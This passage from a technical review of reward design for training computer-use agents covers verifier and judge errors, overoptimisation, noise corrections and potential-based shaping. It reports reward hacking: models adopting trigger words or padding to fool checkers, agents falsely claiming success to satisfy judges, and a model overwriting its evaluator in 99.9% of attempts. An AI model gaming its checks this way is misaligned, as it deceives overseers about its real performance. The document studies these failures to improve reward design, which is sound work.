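| Never enters the right total | Failure | 0 | 70% | 0% |

At the start, the judge accepts every success and 20 of every 90 failures. Its false positive rate is 22% and its $J$ is 0.78, better than either reward in the earlier comparison. Training removes the attempts with no total, but it doesn't favour saving, because saved and unsaved attempts earn the same reward. If the ratio of saved to unsaved stays the same among the remaining attempts, success levels off at 33%. By then the judge accepts every remaining failure, so its false positive rate is 100% and $J$ is 0.

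Rad and colleagues' equations imply that when GRPO rewards several behaviours equally, the most common one gradually displaces the others. The unsaved attempts started out twice as common as the successful ones, so the success rate could rise at first and then fall towards zero.

Repeatable reward errors are more dangerous than random ones. Random errors don't favor any particular kind of failure. But if the reward always credits the same kind, the policy can produce that failure more often, and the error rate rises as training goes on.

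Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this by adding errors to a perfect checker for arithmetic. They trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. With correct rewards, the models improved from about 20% to about 90%. Moderate random errors delayed this but hardly changed the final result. Repeatable false positives did lasting damage:

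- When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, its false positive rate rose to almost 100% by about step 50 and progress stalled.
- When it accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi's survey, compared with 85.6% under correct rewards.
- When the word was "python", accuracy collapsed to 0.6%.

The two words led to different behaviour. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly. Answers with "python" contained computer code that the model couldn't run, followed by an invented output. Egashira and colleagues measure the difference with what they call conditional advantage. Write $A^*$ for the advantage that an answer would have under a perfect reward. The conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ is the average of $A^*$ over the answers that contain $t$:

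$$C(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[A^* \mid \text{answer contains } t\right]$$

A common trigger with a negative value tends to cause a collapse, because rewarding it reinforces bad answers. A trigger with a positive value tends to cause a plateau. Rare triggers with negative values usually die out during training and do little harm.

In the workbook example, stopping before the save has a negative conditional advantage because every attempt that stops there fails. A judge that credits confident closing messages would probably do less damage than one that credits stopping before the save, because the agent can write a confident message and still save the file.

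The error rate at the start of training doesn't predict these outcomes. Egashira and colleagues compared a checker that accepted answers slightly too high or too low with one that accepted errors in only one direction. The second began with fewer false positives but led to worse results, probably because it pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Repeatable false negatives did much less harm. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, so at first it rejected almost all correct answers. One model learned to answer in Chinese. The other padded its answers with repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. Models can adapt this way only if the checker accepts some form of the correct answer. Some OSWorld tasks have the wrong expected answer, so a correct attempt at them can never earn the reward.

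### A leaky reward that did little harm

Repeatable false positives don't always dominate training. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studied naturally occurring errors in the tests for a set of Python problems. Each problem has about three original tests, which accept the same wrong programs every time. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, fixing the question, the method and the threshold for an important effect before the results existed.

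One group of models trained on 250 problems with the original tests as the reward. Another trained on the same problems with a separate set of about 105 generated tests per problem. After 400 steps, the models had these results:

- The average training reward was 8.37 percentage points higher with the original tests.
- On 292 unseen problems, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points worse, with an upper bound of 0.75 points.
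- The share of rewarded programs that were false positives didn't grow, and a further run to 800 steps found no growth either.

The extra reward therefore reflected easier tests, with no measurable loss of ability. Zhang's evidence suggests that training mostly selected mistakes the models already made. On most of the problems with persistent false positives, untrained models produced the same wrong outputs. These errors also had little in common. On the problem with the most errors, all 55 wrong programs in the audit were different, so there was no single trick to learn.

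These results come from models with only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and larger ones might find better exploits. In addition, about half of the apparent false positives in the main experiment were not clearly wrong programs, because the generated tests were themselves faulty.

Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each problem and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the generated ones. These counts predicted well where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. Developers of computer-use agents could take a similar precaution with little effort by running the untrained agent several times on a desktop task and having people inspect the attempts that earned a reward.

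### What this means for verifiers and judges

A gap in a verifier often affects only one task. An agent could learn to zoom out too far on OSWorld's zoom task, but that habit would earn no reward on an email task. In this respect, many verifier errors resemble Zhang's scattered wrong programs, although an agent that trains repeatedly on the same few tasks could still learn to exploit each gap.

An agent can gain more reward by exploiting a gap in a verifier when many reward programs share the same code. If many of them press Ctrl+S before they read the file, an agent that never saves loses no reward on any of those tasks. A verifier that is too narrow can also teach an odd habit. The car-rental check that requires a noon pickup could train an agent to choose noon whether or not the user asked for it, much as the arithmetic model switched to Chinese.

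A judge usually scores every task with the same model and prompt, so a trick that fools it on one task may work on all of them. False claims of success are the obvious candidate, because the judges that Sun and colleagues tested in *OSReward* relied heavily on the agent's text. Most policies already end some failed attempts with such a claim, so training doesn't need to discover the behaviour.

These arguments favour verifiers, but a direct comparison gave mixed results. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained two agents on OSWorld tasks in Chrome, LibreOffice's presentation program Impress and the operating system. The reward came from either the benchmark's own verifiers or one of three judges, and the verifiers then measured success on separate tasks. Averaged over both agents, success was 26.5% with the verifier reward, 24.8% and 24.1% with two older judges, and 29.8% with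 the paper's own judge. That judge gives graded scores, so its result doesn't isolate the effect of its errors.

A smaller experiment used pass-or-fail rewards from both the verifiers and the new judge. On Impress, one agent solved 43.0% of its training tasks during training with the verifiers and 21.1% with the judge, but on the test tasks it solved 30.4% with the verifiers and 35.9% with the judge. The agent may have learned what satisfied those particular verifiers without becoming generally better, since each application had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. The comparison is inconclusive because it covers a single agent and application, and repeated runs differed by about 2 points.

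### Reward overoptimisation

Researchers studied the same problem, called overoptimisation, in language models before computer-use agents became common. Overoptimisation occurs when further training raises the measured reward but lowers the true one. The classic experiment is in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Because human ratings are expensive, they used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. They then optimised language models against other reward models that only approximated the gold one.

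*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports that as each policy moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then fell. The rise was roughly proportional to the square root of the distance moved, measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. A learned reward can therefore be useful early in training and harmful later, even though the reward model never changes.

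Later work found similar divergences elsewhere:

- In a robotics experiment, *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a vision-language model to reward a simulated robot for assembling a nut. The reward rose steadily during training, but the robot never completed the task. The model had credited attempts before the nut was in place.
- Gupta and Joshi describe a language model that trained with a judge susceptible to certain opening phrases. Eventually 94% of its outputs were just the words "Thought Process:".
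- Wan and colleagues measured the effect in computer use. When they trained an agent with CUAJudge, one of the older judges, the share of attempts that the judge passed rose by 30.1 percentage points. The share that passed the benchmark's verifiers rose by 5.1.

In the computer-use result, the gap widened, but true success still improved, so this was not full overoptimisation. Some of the gap may come from verifiers wrongly rejecting valid attempts.

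A model can overoptimise against a verifier even when the verifier is fixed code. Gupta and Joshi report that in one study of logic puzzles, a rule-based checker's rewards began to diverge from true success at about step 250. In another study, a model that could overwrite the program evaluating its code did so in 99.9% of attempts. Computer-use agents often control the machine that the verifier inspects, so a verifier that stores its answers or code there would be open to the same risk.

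### Correcting a noisy reward

A developer who knows the error rates can remove the average distortion. Rearranging the formula for the expected reward gives a corrected reward

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R - f}{J}$$

The corrected reward averages 1 for successful attempts and 0 for failed ones. With the lenient reward from the earlier comparison, a pass verdict is corrected to 1 and a fail verdict to −0.67. With the strict reward, a pass verdict is corrected to 1.67 and a fail verdict to 0.

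Sumyk and Kosovan applied this formula to desktop agents. Their judge sees the instruction and the final screenshot. They set aside a third of their own tasks to estimate its error rates on each operating system, and then trained with PPO. These are the success rates in percent for agents trained separately on each system:

| Benchmark | Before training | Raw reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
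| macOSWorld | 8.4 | 14.9 | 20.3 |
| Windows Agent Arena | 33.1 | 35.7 | 44.2 |
| OSWorld | 28.3 | 41.8 | 43.2 |

The paper's conclusion says that raw rewards slightly reduced performance on OSWorld, but its results table shows the gain given here.

The size of the improvement is puzzling. On each operating system, the formula subtracts one constant from every reward and divides by another, so it never changes which attempts score higher. GRPO would cancel the formula's effect completely, because it subtracts the mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. In PPO, the formula mainly changes the scale of the rewards, so a different learning rate might produce some of the same gain. Egashira and colleagues make this criticism of a related correction.

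Corrections for GRPO therefore have to act after the group normalisation. Gupta and Joshi describe two such methods. One needs only the false negative rate, which it estimates during training by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second checker. In a mathematics experiment where the original checker rejected certain formats, this method raised accuracy from 20.4% to 31.2%. With naturally occurring errors, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

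The other method, *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), uses both error rates. Its analysis shows that the correction raises the reward's variance to $q(1-q)/J^2$. At 10% true success, the variance is 0.16 for the strict reward and 0.69 for the lenient one, compared with 0.09 for a perfect reward. As $J$ approaches zero, the corrected reward becomes almost entirely noise.

All these corrections assume that the error rates are known and don't depend on how an attempt failed. Sumyk and Kosovan acknowledge that the rates may vary between tasks and change as the agent improves. In the unsaved workbook example, the false positive rate rises from 22% to 100%, and no constant can make the reward distinguish saved from unsaved files. According to Gupta and Joshi, neither of the two GRPO corrections has been tested against false positives that the policy can exploit.

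Another approach is to skip doubtful updates. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Audit-First VAPO*, point out that making an update smaller doesn't help if it goes in the wrong direction. Their method accepts an update, refers it to a second checker or discards it. It uses attempts with known correct labels to set thresholds that keep the share of harmful updates below a chosen limit. When the method was used to train a small model on school mathematics problems, it used 41% of the proposed updates, of which about 7% were harmful. The guarantee no longer holds once the policy or the checker changes, so developers have to label new attempts as training proceeds.

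Occasional access to a correct reward helps more directly. Egashira and colleagues alternated their faulty checker with a perfect one. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten overcame most plateaus, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. For desktop tasks, a human reviewer or a more thorough judge could supply the correct reward, but at a much higher cost per attempt.

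Developers can also update the judge as the agent changes. Hu and colleagues describe WebRL, a system for web agents that trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts, so that the model learns from the behaviour it has to score. Gupta and Joshi report a similar defence for language-model judges. After researchers retrained a judge on phrases that had fooled it, the average number of false positives per training run fell from 655 to 42, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the retrained judges 9% to 31% of the time.

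## What continuous shaping means

Continuous shaping means using graded values instead of, or in addition to, a pass-or-fail reward. The term covers five different things. Some can change which behaviour earns the most reward on average, while others only change how quickly the agent learns it.

| Kind of graded reward | Example in the workbook task | Can it change which behaviour is best? |
|---|---|---|
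| Partial credit at the end | Half the reward for a correct total in an unsaved file | Yes, if full success is uncertain |
| Distance score for one action | More reward for a click nearer the save button | Yes, if the agent is unsure where to click |
| Judge's confidence | A reward of 0.8 if the judge thinks success is 80% likely | Yes, unless the judge is calibrated for every behaviour |
| Cost for time or steps | A deduction of 0.01 per action | Yes |
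| Progress score at each step | A reward for entering the total and another for saving | Usually, but one form cannot |

### Partial credit at the end

Suppose a task requires two changes to a workbook. The agent can run a macro that makes both changes 40% of the time and otherwise makes neither, or it can edit by hand, which always makes the first change but never the second. With a pass-or-fail reward, the macro earns 0.4 on average and editing by hand earns 0. If each change is instead worth 0.5, the macro still earns 0.4 on average but editing by hand earns 0.5, so the agent maximizes its reward by using a method that never completes the task.

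The risk is smaller if partial credit is added to the reward for success instead of replacing it. *ProCredit* (Ma, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that operate apps through commands rather than the screen. It scores each attempt as $R + c\,\Phi$, where $R$ is 1 for full success and 0 otherwise, $\Phi$ is the fraction of checks passed at the end, and $c$ is 0.5. Under this score, the macro earns 0.6 on average and editing by hand earns 0.25. Editing by hand would score higher only if $c$ were above 4.

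They also prove that if some policy can complete the task every time, the policies with the highest average score are exactly those with the highest success rate. If no policy can, maximizing the average score trades some chance of success for partial completion, at a rate set by $c$.

### A distance score for one action

A hit-or-miss reward gives 0 to a click one pixel outside a button and 0 to a click on the far side of the screen, so the agent can't learn that one was closer. Hu and colleagues describe a system called UI-AGILE that uses the distance $d$ from the target and a threshold $D$:

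$$R = \max(0,\ 1 - d/D)$$

If the agent knows which button to click, clicking the button's centre earns the most reward and also counts as a hit, so the distance score mainly makes learning faster.

If the agent is unsure which target is right, the score can reward a click that hits nothing as much as a click on one of the candidates. Suppose two icons are each 20 pixels wide, with centres 40 pixels apart, and each is equally likely to be the right one. With a threshold of 100 pixels, clicking the centre of one icon earns 1 if it is right and 0.6 if it is wrong, an average of 0.8. A click midway between them is 20 pixels from both centres and also earns 0.8. Under a hit-or-miss reward, clicking an icon would earn 0.5 on average and clicking the gap would earn 0.

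Another system in the survey, GUI-G², makes the score fall off faster around small elements, which reduces the reward for clicking between small icons.

### A judge's confidence as the reward

A judge can return its estimated probability of success instead of a yes-or-no verdict. Suppose one agent saves the workbook and stops, and the judge, which can't see the file, gives it 0.8. Another agent doesn't save the workbook but writes that it did, and the judge gives it 0.9. With a yes-or-no verdict, both would probably get a 1. With the probability as the reward, the agent that made the false claim gets more than the one that saved the file.

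This problem would disappear if the judge were calibrated for every behaviour the agent might adopt. The average reward for each behaviour would then equal its true success rate, so the behaviour with the highest average reward would also be the one that succeeds most often. Calibration on the agent's current attempts is not enough, because training changes how the agent behaves.

### Small costs for time or steps

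Developers sometimes penalise each step to discourage wasted actions. The survey by Hu and colleagues includes a phone agent, MobileRL, whose training penalises redundant operations. Even a small penalty can change which behaviour is best. Suppose success earns 1, each step subtracts 0.01, and a hard task takes 30 steps with a 10% chance of success. Attempting it earns 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 on average, while giving up immediately earns −0.01. The penalty can also discourage useful checks. If confirming that a file was saved takes three steps and raises the success rate from 94% to 96%, the check adds 0.02 to the average reward but subtracts 0.03 in penalties.

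Group-relative training can magnify a small per-step penalty. Suppose the penalty is 0.01 per step and four attempts at the same task all fail, after 1, 10, 20 and 30 steps. Their rewards are −0.01, −0.10, −0.20 and −0.30. Subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation gives the one-step attempt an advantage of 1.31, not far below the 1.73 that a single success gets in a group of four. Reducing the penalty to 0.001 per step gives the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor. Penalizing only successful attempts avoids this incentive to quit early, as long as the total penalty stays below the reward for success.

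Discounting has a similar effect without an explicit penalty. It multiplies a reward by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, for every step of delay. With $\gamma = 0.95$, each extra step reduces the credit that earlier steps receive for later rewards by 5%. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". When they applied this discount to the credit for individual turns, their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 24.1 turns on hard tasks instead of 31.2, and its success rate on those tasks fell from 19.4% to 9.8%.

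### Progress bonuses and loops

A progress score rates how close the agent is to finishing. Suppose the score for the workbook task is 0.2 at the start, 0.6 once the right total is in B14, and 0.9 once the file is saved. The simplest way to use these values is to add a bonus to the reward whenever the score rises.

An agent that enters the total, saves and declares the task finished receives bonuses of 0.4 and 0.3, plus 1 for success, or 1.7 in all. But it could also enter the total, undo it and enter it again, earning another 0.4 each time. Without a step limit, the agent can earn any amount of reward this way. With a limit of 15 steps, it can enter the total eight times and collect 3.2, almost twice the reward for doing the task.

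In an early experiment with a simulated bicycle, researchers rewarded the learner for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their account in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

Computer-use agents often repeat themselves even without such a bonus. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) attributes 42% to 49% of three web agents' failures to getting stuck, which it identifies by repeated actions. Most of these loops may not make progress that a bonus would reward, but training could reinforce the ones that do.

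Rewarding each milestone only once would limit the total reward, but the agent would keep the bonus even if it later undid the work. A better solution is to subtract reward when progress is lost.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed how to do this without changing which policies are best. Their method assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called the potential, to every state $s$ of the environment. When an action moves the environment from state $s$ to state $s'$, the agent receives its normal reward plus

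$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Adding this term provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Any other added reward, apart from a rescaling of the original one, may make a worse policy optimal unless we know more about the environment.

The guarantee depends on several conditions, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, and Klassen set out:

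- The original reward stays in place, and $F$ is added to it.
- The potential depends on the state and not on which action the agent chooses there.
- The factor $\gamma$ in $F$ is the same one that discounts the agent's rewards.
- If attempts can end, every terminal state has a potential of 0. This includes attempts that end at a step limit.
- If there is no discounting, so that $\gamma = 1$, every attempt must eventually end.

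The standard form of the theorem covers discounted tasks that continue indefinitely, for which the potential must be bounded. The condition on terminal states therefore comes from later work. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a version of the theorem in which the potential depends on the history of the attempt, which suits an agent that sees only screenshots.

The proof adds up the shaping terms over an attempt that starts in $s_0$ and ends after $T$ steps in $s_T$. Each term is discounted according to when it arrives:

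$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t}\,\Phi(s_t) - \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\,\Phi(s_t)$$

Every potential from $s_1$ to $s_{T-1}$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. This leaves

$$\gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

When the terminal potential is 0, the shaping rewards sum to $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent can't change its starting state, so shaping shifts every policy's total reward by the same amount and leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

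Here is the three-step workbook attempt with $\gamma = 1$:

| Step | Potential before | Potential after | Bonus for increases only | Potential-based term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the total | 0.2 | 0.6 | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Save the file | 0.6 | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Declare the task finished | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Sum | | | +0.7 | −0.2 |

If the agent enters the total and then undoes it, the potential-based terms are +0.4 and −0.4, so the loop adds no net reward, however often the agent repeats it. When the attempt ends, the shaping terms still add up to −0.2.

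The shaping term needs the same discount as the rewards. If rewards are discounted by $\gamma = 0.9$ but the shaping term is $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, entering the total earns 0.4 and undoing it one step later loses 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the agent gains 0.04 from the loop. Changing the term to $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ brings the total for the whole attempt back to −0.2.

### A wrong potential can still slow learning

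The proof doesn't require the potential to be accurate. If a judge supplies the potential and mistakenly gives the saved workbook 0.3 instead of 0.9, saving adds −0.3 and finishing adds another −0.3, but the three terms still add up to −0.2. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) uses a language model's scores as the potential and notes that they can be arbitrarily wrong in any state without changing the optimal policies. Shaping doesn't correct errors in the original reward, however. If that reward counts an unsaved file as a success, stopping without saving remains just as good under shaping.

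The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning takes. In this example, saving brings an immediate penalty, so an agent may need many attempts to discover that saving leads to success. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) studied shaping with neural networks. According to Bahrpeyma, they found that adding a constant to the potential affected how well shaping worked, although in theory the constant should make no difference.

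Developers may want to improve a potential during training. Bahrpeyma explains that the guarantee can still hold if each state's potential comes from the version in use when the agent visited that state, because the terms still cancel. They no longer cancel if the software later rescores only one of the two potentials in a stored step.

### Group comparison removes the shaping term

Attempts in a GRPO group share a starting state, so adding the summed shaping terms to each attempt's reward changes every reward by the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. GRPO then removes this amount when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

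For example, four workbook attempts with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 would have shaped rewards of 0.8, −0.2, −0.2 and −0.2. The mean falls from 0.25 to 0.05, but the differences from the mean remain 0.75, −0.25, −0.25 and −0.25. The standard deviation is also unchanged, so the advantages are identical. A group in which every attempt fails still provides no reward signal.

Potential-based shaping therefore helps here only if training credits steps separately. One way is to credit each step with the rewards from that step onwards. Without discounting, the shaping terms from state $s_t$ onwards add up to $-\Phi(s_t)$, so the credit is

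$$R - \Phi(s_t)$$

where $R$ is the outcome reward. In an attempt that enters the right total and stops without saving, the correct formula gets −0.2 and the decision to stop gets −0.6. Ordinary GRPO would penalise both actions equally. If the potential equals the probability of success from each state, the credit is the actual result minus the expected one, so the failure counts most heavily against actions taken when success was likely.

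However, the theorem no longer applies exactly when steps are credited separately. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, uses the theorem only to argue for the form of its step reward, because group normalisation and an approximate potential prevent an exact guarantee.

Good potentials can also require a lot of computation. Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested this on mathematics problems. They cut each solution into six segments and had the model finish it several times from each cut. The share of correct endings estimated the chance of success at that point, and each segment's credit was the change in that estimate. After the same number of updates, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way was 1.5 percentage points more accurate than one trained with ordinary GRPO. But the extra endings made up 91% of the text the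 model generated. It was 14.3 points less accurate than the ordinary GRPO model when both generated the same amount of text, and 7.8 points less accurate when both trained for the same time. A desktop agent would also need a copy of the virtual machine in the right state for every extra ending.

### A non-zero terminal potential is partial credit

If the final state's potential is not set to zero, the shaping terms add up to $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$. Subtracting the group mean removes the second term, which is the same for every attempt. The first term depends on how far the agent got, so it is partial credit.

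Ma and colleagues illustrate this with a task that requires three changes to a phone's alarms. They use the fraction of these changes completed as $\Phi$, with a weight of 0.5. The last two columns show the advantages when the terminal potential is kept and when it is set to zero.

| Attempt | Changes made | Score with terminal potential | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
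| A | 0 of 3 | 0 | −0.78 | −0.58 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 0.33 | −0.35 | −0.58 |
| C | 3 of 3 | 1.5 | 1.13 | 1.15 |

Keeping the terminal potential distinguishes the two failures, and would do so even if attempt C had also failed. Ma and colleagues keep it for this reason, although the gain in their experiments came from crediting progress to individual turns rather than from adding it to the total. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) also keeps the terminal potential, giving up the guarantee to try to speed up learning.

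The difference is easy to miss when a method is described in terms of potentials. *A Subgoal-driven Framework* adds a learned progress score to a web agent's reward as $\alpha\,[P(s') - P(s)]$, where $P$ is the predicted progress and $\alpha$ is a weight. The formula has no $\gamma$, and the method doesn't set the final score to zero. The paper acknowledges that this departs from classical potential-based shaping. It also argues that the method doesn't bias the agent away from completing the task, but the theorem doesn't support that claim. Without discounting, the terms add up to $\alpha\,[P(s_T) - P(s_0)]$, so an agent can earn more by ending in a state whose progress the model overestimates.

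## Continuous scores from a verifier

Suppose an agent completes a task in 2% of its attempts. The chance that a group of eight attempts contains no success is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, and a pass-or-fail reward provides no signal for such a group. For groups of 16, the size that Wang and colleagues used for CUA-Gym, the chance is still 72%.

The problem can be worse if the 2% is an average over many tasks. An agent that always solves two tasks in a hundred and never solves the rest gets equal rewards within every group.

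A graded score can distinguish between the failures. If half of the failed attempts make one of three required changes and the other half make two, the chance that all eight attempts get the same score is less than 1%. A verifier's rules are fixed, so different scores always come from different states. Grading doesn't help if all eight attempts fail in the same way.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports two pass-or-fail runs with this problem. In one, the model could not do the task, and the reward stayed at 0 for 156 steps. In the other, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem. Every attempt failed on about 70% of the steps, so those steps were wasted. Verma had drafted the order to stop the run before noticing that the model was learning steadily from the other steps.

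Verma therefore recommends a graded reward wherever a program can measure the quality of an attempt. A pass-or-fail reward is fine, however, if the task is truly pass or fail and the model already completes it sometimes.

### Scoring a click by its distance

A program can easily grade a click by measuring how far it landed from the target. But the linear distance score described earlier had a flaw, because a click in the gap between two small, adjacent icons earned as much on average as a click on one of them.

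GUI-G² (2025) uses a Gaussian score, a bell-shaped curve scaled to the size of the element. For a click at $(x, y)$ and an element with centre $(c_x, c_y)$, width $w$ and height $h$, a simple score of this kind is

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left[\left(\frac{x - c_x}{\alpha w}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{y - c_y}{\alpha h}\right)^2\right]\right)$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how wide the curve is compared with the element. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a click on the centre earns 1, a click on the middle of the left or right edge earns 0.61, and a click one full width from the centre earns 0.14.

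In the earlier example of two 20-pixel icons whose centres are 40 pixels apart, clicking an icon now earns 0.50 on average and clicking the gap earns 0.14, so the agent does better by choosing an icon.

With a narrow curve, clicks 100 and 300 pixels from the icon both score 0 to many decimal places, so a group of distant clicks again provides almost no signal. With a wider curve ($\alpha = 5$), those clicks would score 0.61 and 0.01, but a click in the gap between the icons would score 0.98, slightly more than the 0.96 for clicking an icon. No single width is best for both guiding bad clicks and distinguishing neighbouring elements.

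Verma trained a model on the related task of drawing a box around an object described in words. The reward was the area shared by the predicted and correct boxes, divided by the total area they cover. It rose from 0.321 to 0.881 by step 44, then fell to 0.790 by step 84. Verma did not do a matching run with a pass-or-fail reward, so the result shows that a model can learn from a continuous score, but not that it learns better than it would from a pass-or-fail one.

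Verma argues that this reward is hard to exploit because the model can raise it only by locating the object more accurately. The argument is weaker for clicks, because a click just outside a button does nothing or presses the button next to it, whereas a box that mostly overlaps the object is nearly right.

### Scoring a task by the conditions it meets

Hu and colleagues describe the typical reward for a whole task as 1 for completion and 0 otherwise, given after 50 to 200 steps. Shi and colleagues give an example from OSWorld 2.0, in which the agent must search emails for the right approval letter among similar ones and then compile a checklist covering ten files. The task takes dozens of steps, but the grader makes a single comparison with a reference file and returns 0 or 1. On the public leaderboard, one of the strongest models scored 0 on this task and two weaker models scored 1.

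Shi and colleagues call this a ranking inversion caused by all-or-nothing grading. However, the scores may be correct, because a strong model can fail a task that weaker ones complete. The clearer problem is that the strong model gets a 0 whether it made one mistake at the end or never found the letter.

The usual alternative is to split the task into conditions and add up the credit for each one:

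$$R = \sum_i w_i\, c_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if the final state meets condition $i$, 0 if it doesn't, and sometimes a fraction in between. The weight $w_i$ is the condition's share of the score. The reward scripts in CUA-Gym work this way. The table shows four of them, each with an incomplete result and the score that result would get.

| Task | What earns credit | Incomplete result | Score |
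|---|---|---|---|
| Sort six files into folders | One sixth for each file that is in the right folder and no longer on the desktop | Four files moved, two copied | 0.67 |
| Analyse 50 expenses from a PDF | Rows and headings 0.20, checking formulas 0.15, discrepancy formulas 0.15, highlighted rows 0.20, summary sheet 0.15, pie chart 0.15 | Everything except the chart | 0.85 |
| Set how a code editor treats two file types | Any file-type setting 0.35, first type correct 0.35, second type correct 0.30 | Only the second type correct | 0.65 |
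| Chart monthly sales | A chart exists 0.30, column type 0.20, right data 0.20, chart title 0.15, axis titles 0.15 | A well-labelled column chart of the wrong cells | 0.80 |

The agent that writes these scripts is told to award points only for changes the task introduces, so a check that passes before the computer-use agent has done anything must not earn credit. In a task that involves setting up a page for printing, for example, the script gives credit for orientation, margins and an inserted image, but not for the paper size, which is already right in any new file.

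Graded scores also affect how training should calculate advantages. Suppose that seven attempts score 0.40 and one scores 0.46. Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives the best attempt an advantage of 2.65, the same as a single full success among seven total failures. Without the division, the best attempt's advantage is 0.05 and the full success's is 0.88, which reflects how much each achieved. Wang and colleagues left out the division because it amplifies noise when nearly all attempts in a group score the same.

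### Little direct evidence from computer use

CUA-Gym's results show that agents can improve with graded verifiers, and Wang and colleagues saw no sign of reward rising while success fell. But they did not train a model with pass-or-fail versions of the same scripts, so it is unclear how much the grading contributed.

Grading may not have been essential there, because the smaller model already completed about half of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified before reinforcement learning. At that rate, a group of 16 attempts almost never fails entirely. Grading would have mattered most on the hardest training tasks, but the published results don't report those tasks separately.

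Ma and colleagues came closest to a direct test, using agents that operate apps through commands. They added the fraction of passed checks to the final reward, but their gain came from crediting progress to individual turns.

Other methods also help an agent learn from tasks it always fails. Verma fixed the run with 156 steps of zero reward by starting with an easier task and gradually raising the difficulty. SCALECUA similarly splits failed tasks into easier ones. *Step-GUI Technical Report* describes labeling each attempt only as a success or a failure, then using a language model to turn the attempts into training examples. Successful attempts provide examples of which action to take next, while failed ones provide only other material, such as summaries of the screen and predictions of what an action will do. The agent can then learn from failed attempts how the software behaves without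 learning to repeat its mistakes.

### Points for the wrong things

A verifier can calculate a score exactly and still measure progress badly. Suppose a verifier for the workbook task compares cells B2 to B14 with a finished copy and gives equal credit for each match. The twelve expenses are already there, so the untouched file scores 12/13, or 92%. Entering the right total and saving adds only 8 percentage points. In practice, Shi and colleagues found that some weak checks gave more than 80% to blank templates or unedited original files.

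CUA-Gym's scripts avoid this by requiring the starting state to score 0, but easy conditions can still make up much of the score. One task asks the agent to read the results of a vote on ten features in a chat channel, present them in five slides and export a PDF. According to the published code, an agent that never opens the channel can earn up to 0.40:

- 0.10 for making five slides
- 0.10 for the right words in the title
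- 0.15 for a five-page PDF with a matching first page
- 0.05 for mentioning a roadmap and deferred items

If an agent reads the vote, makes the first three slides perfectly, including the full table of results, and then stops, it earns 0.45. The two attempts score almost the same, although the agent did the research in only one of them.

A script can also count the same achievement twice. In the code editor task, any correct setting also meets the condition that a setting exists, so the first correct file type earns at least 0.65 and the second earns at most 0.35. Shi and colleagues describe a task that required a spreadsheet, a report and a slide deck. The grader checked the same figures in all three, so a single answer earned credit several times.

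An agent can also get close to the expected number without making progress. The expense task has six rows with discrepancies, which the agent must highlight in yellow. The script counts the yellow rows without checking which ones, so highlighting six wrong rows earns the full 0.20, while highlighting only five of the right six earns 0.10. The script also never reads the amounts, so an agent could invent all 50 expenses and still score 1 if the headings, formulas and formatting pass.

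Verma trained a search agent on a graded reward, the F1 score of its answer, which here measures how many words the answer shares with the reference. If the reference is "Marie Curie", the wrong answer "Pierre Curie" scores 0.5. The graded reward restored differences within groups, but while it held steady at about 0.50 during training, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Some of that fall could come from correct answers with extra words, which exact matching rejects. With this reward alone, the agent also made excessive tool calls, and training eventually collapsed.

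### Half-finished work as a resting point

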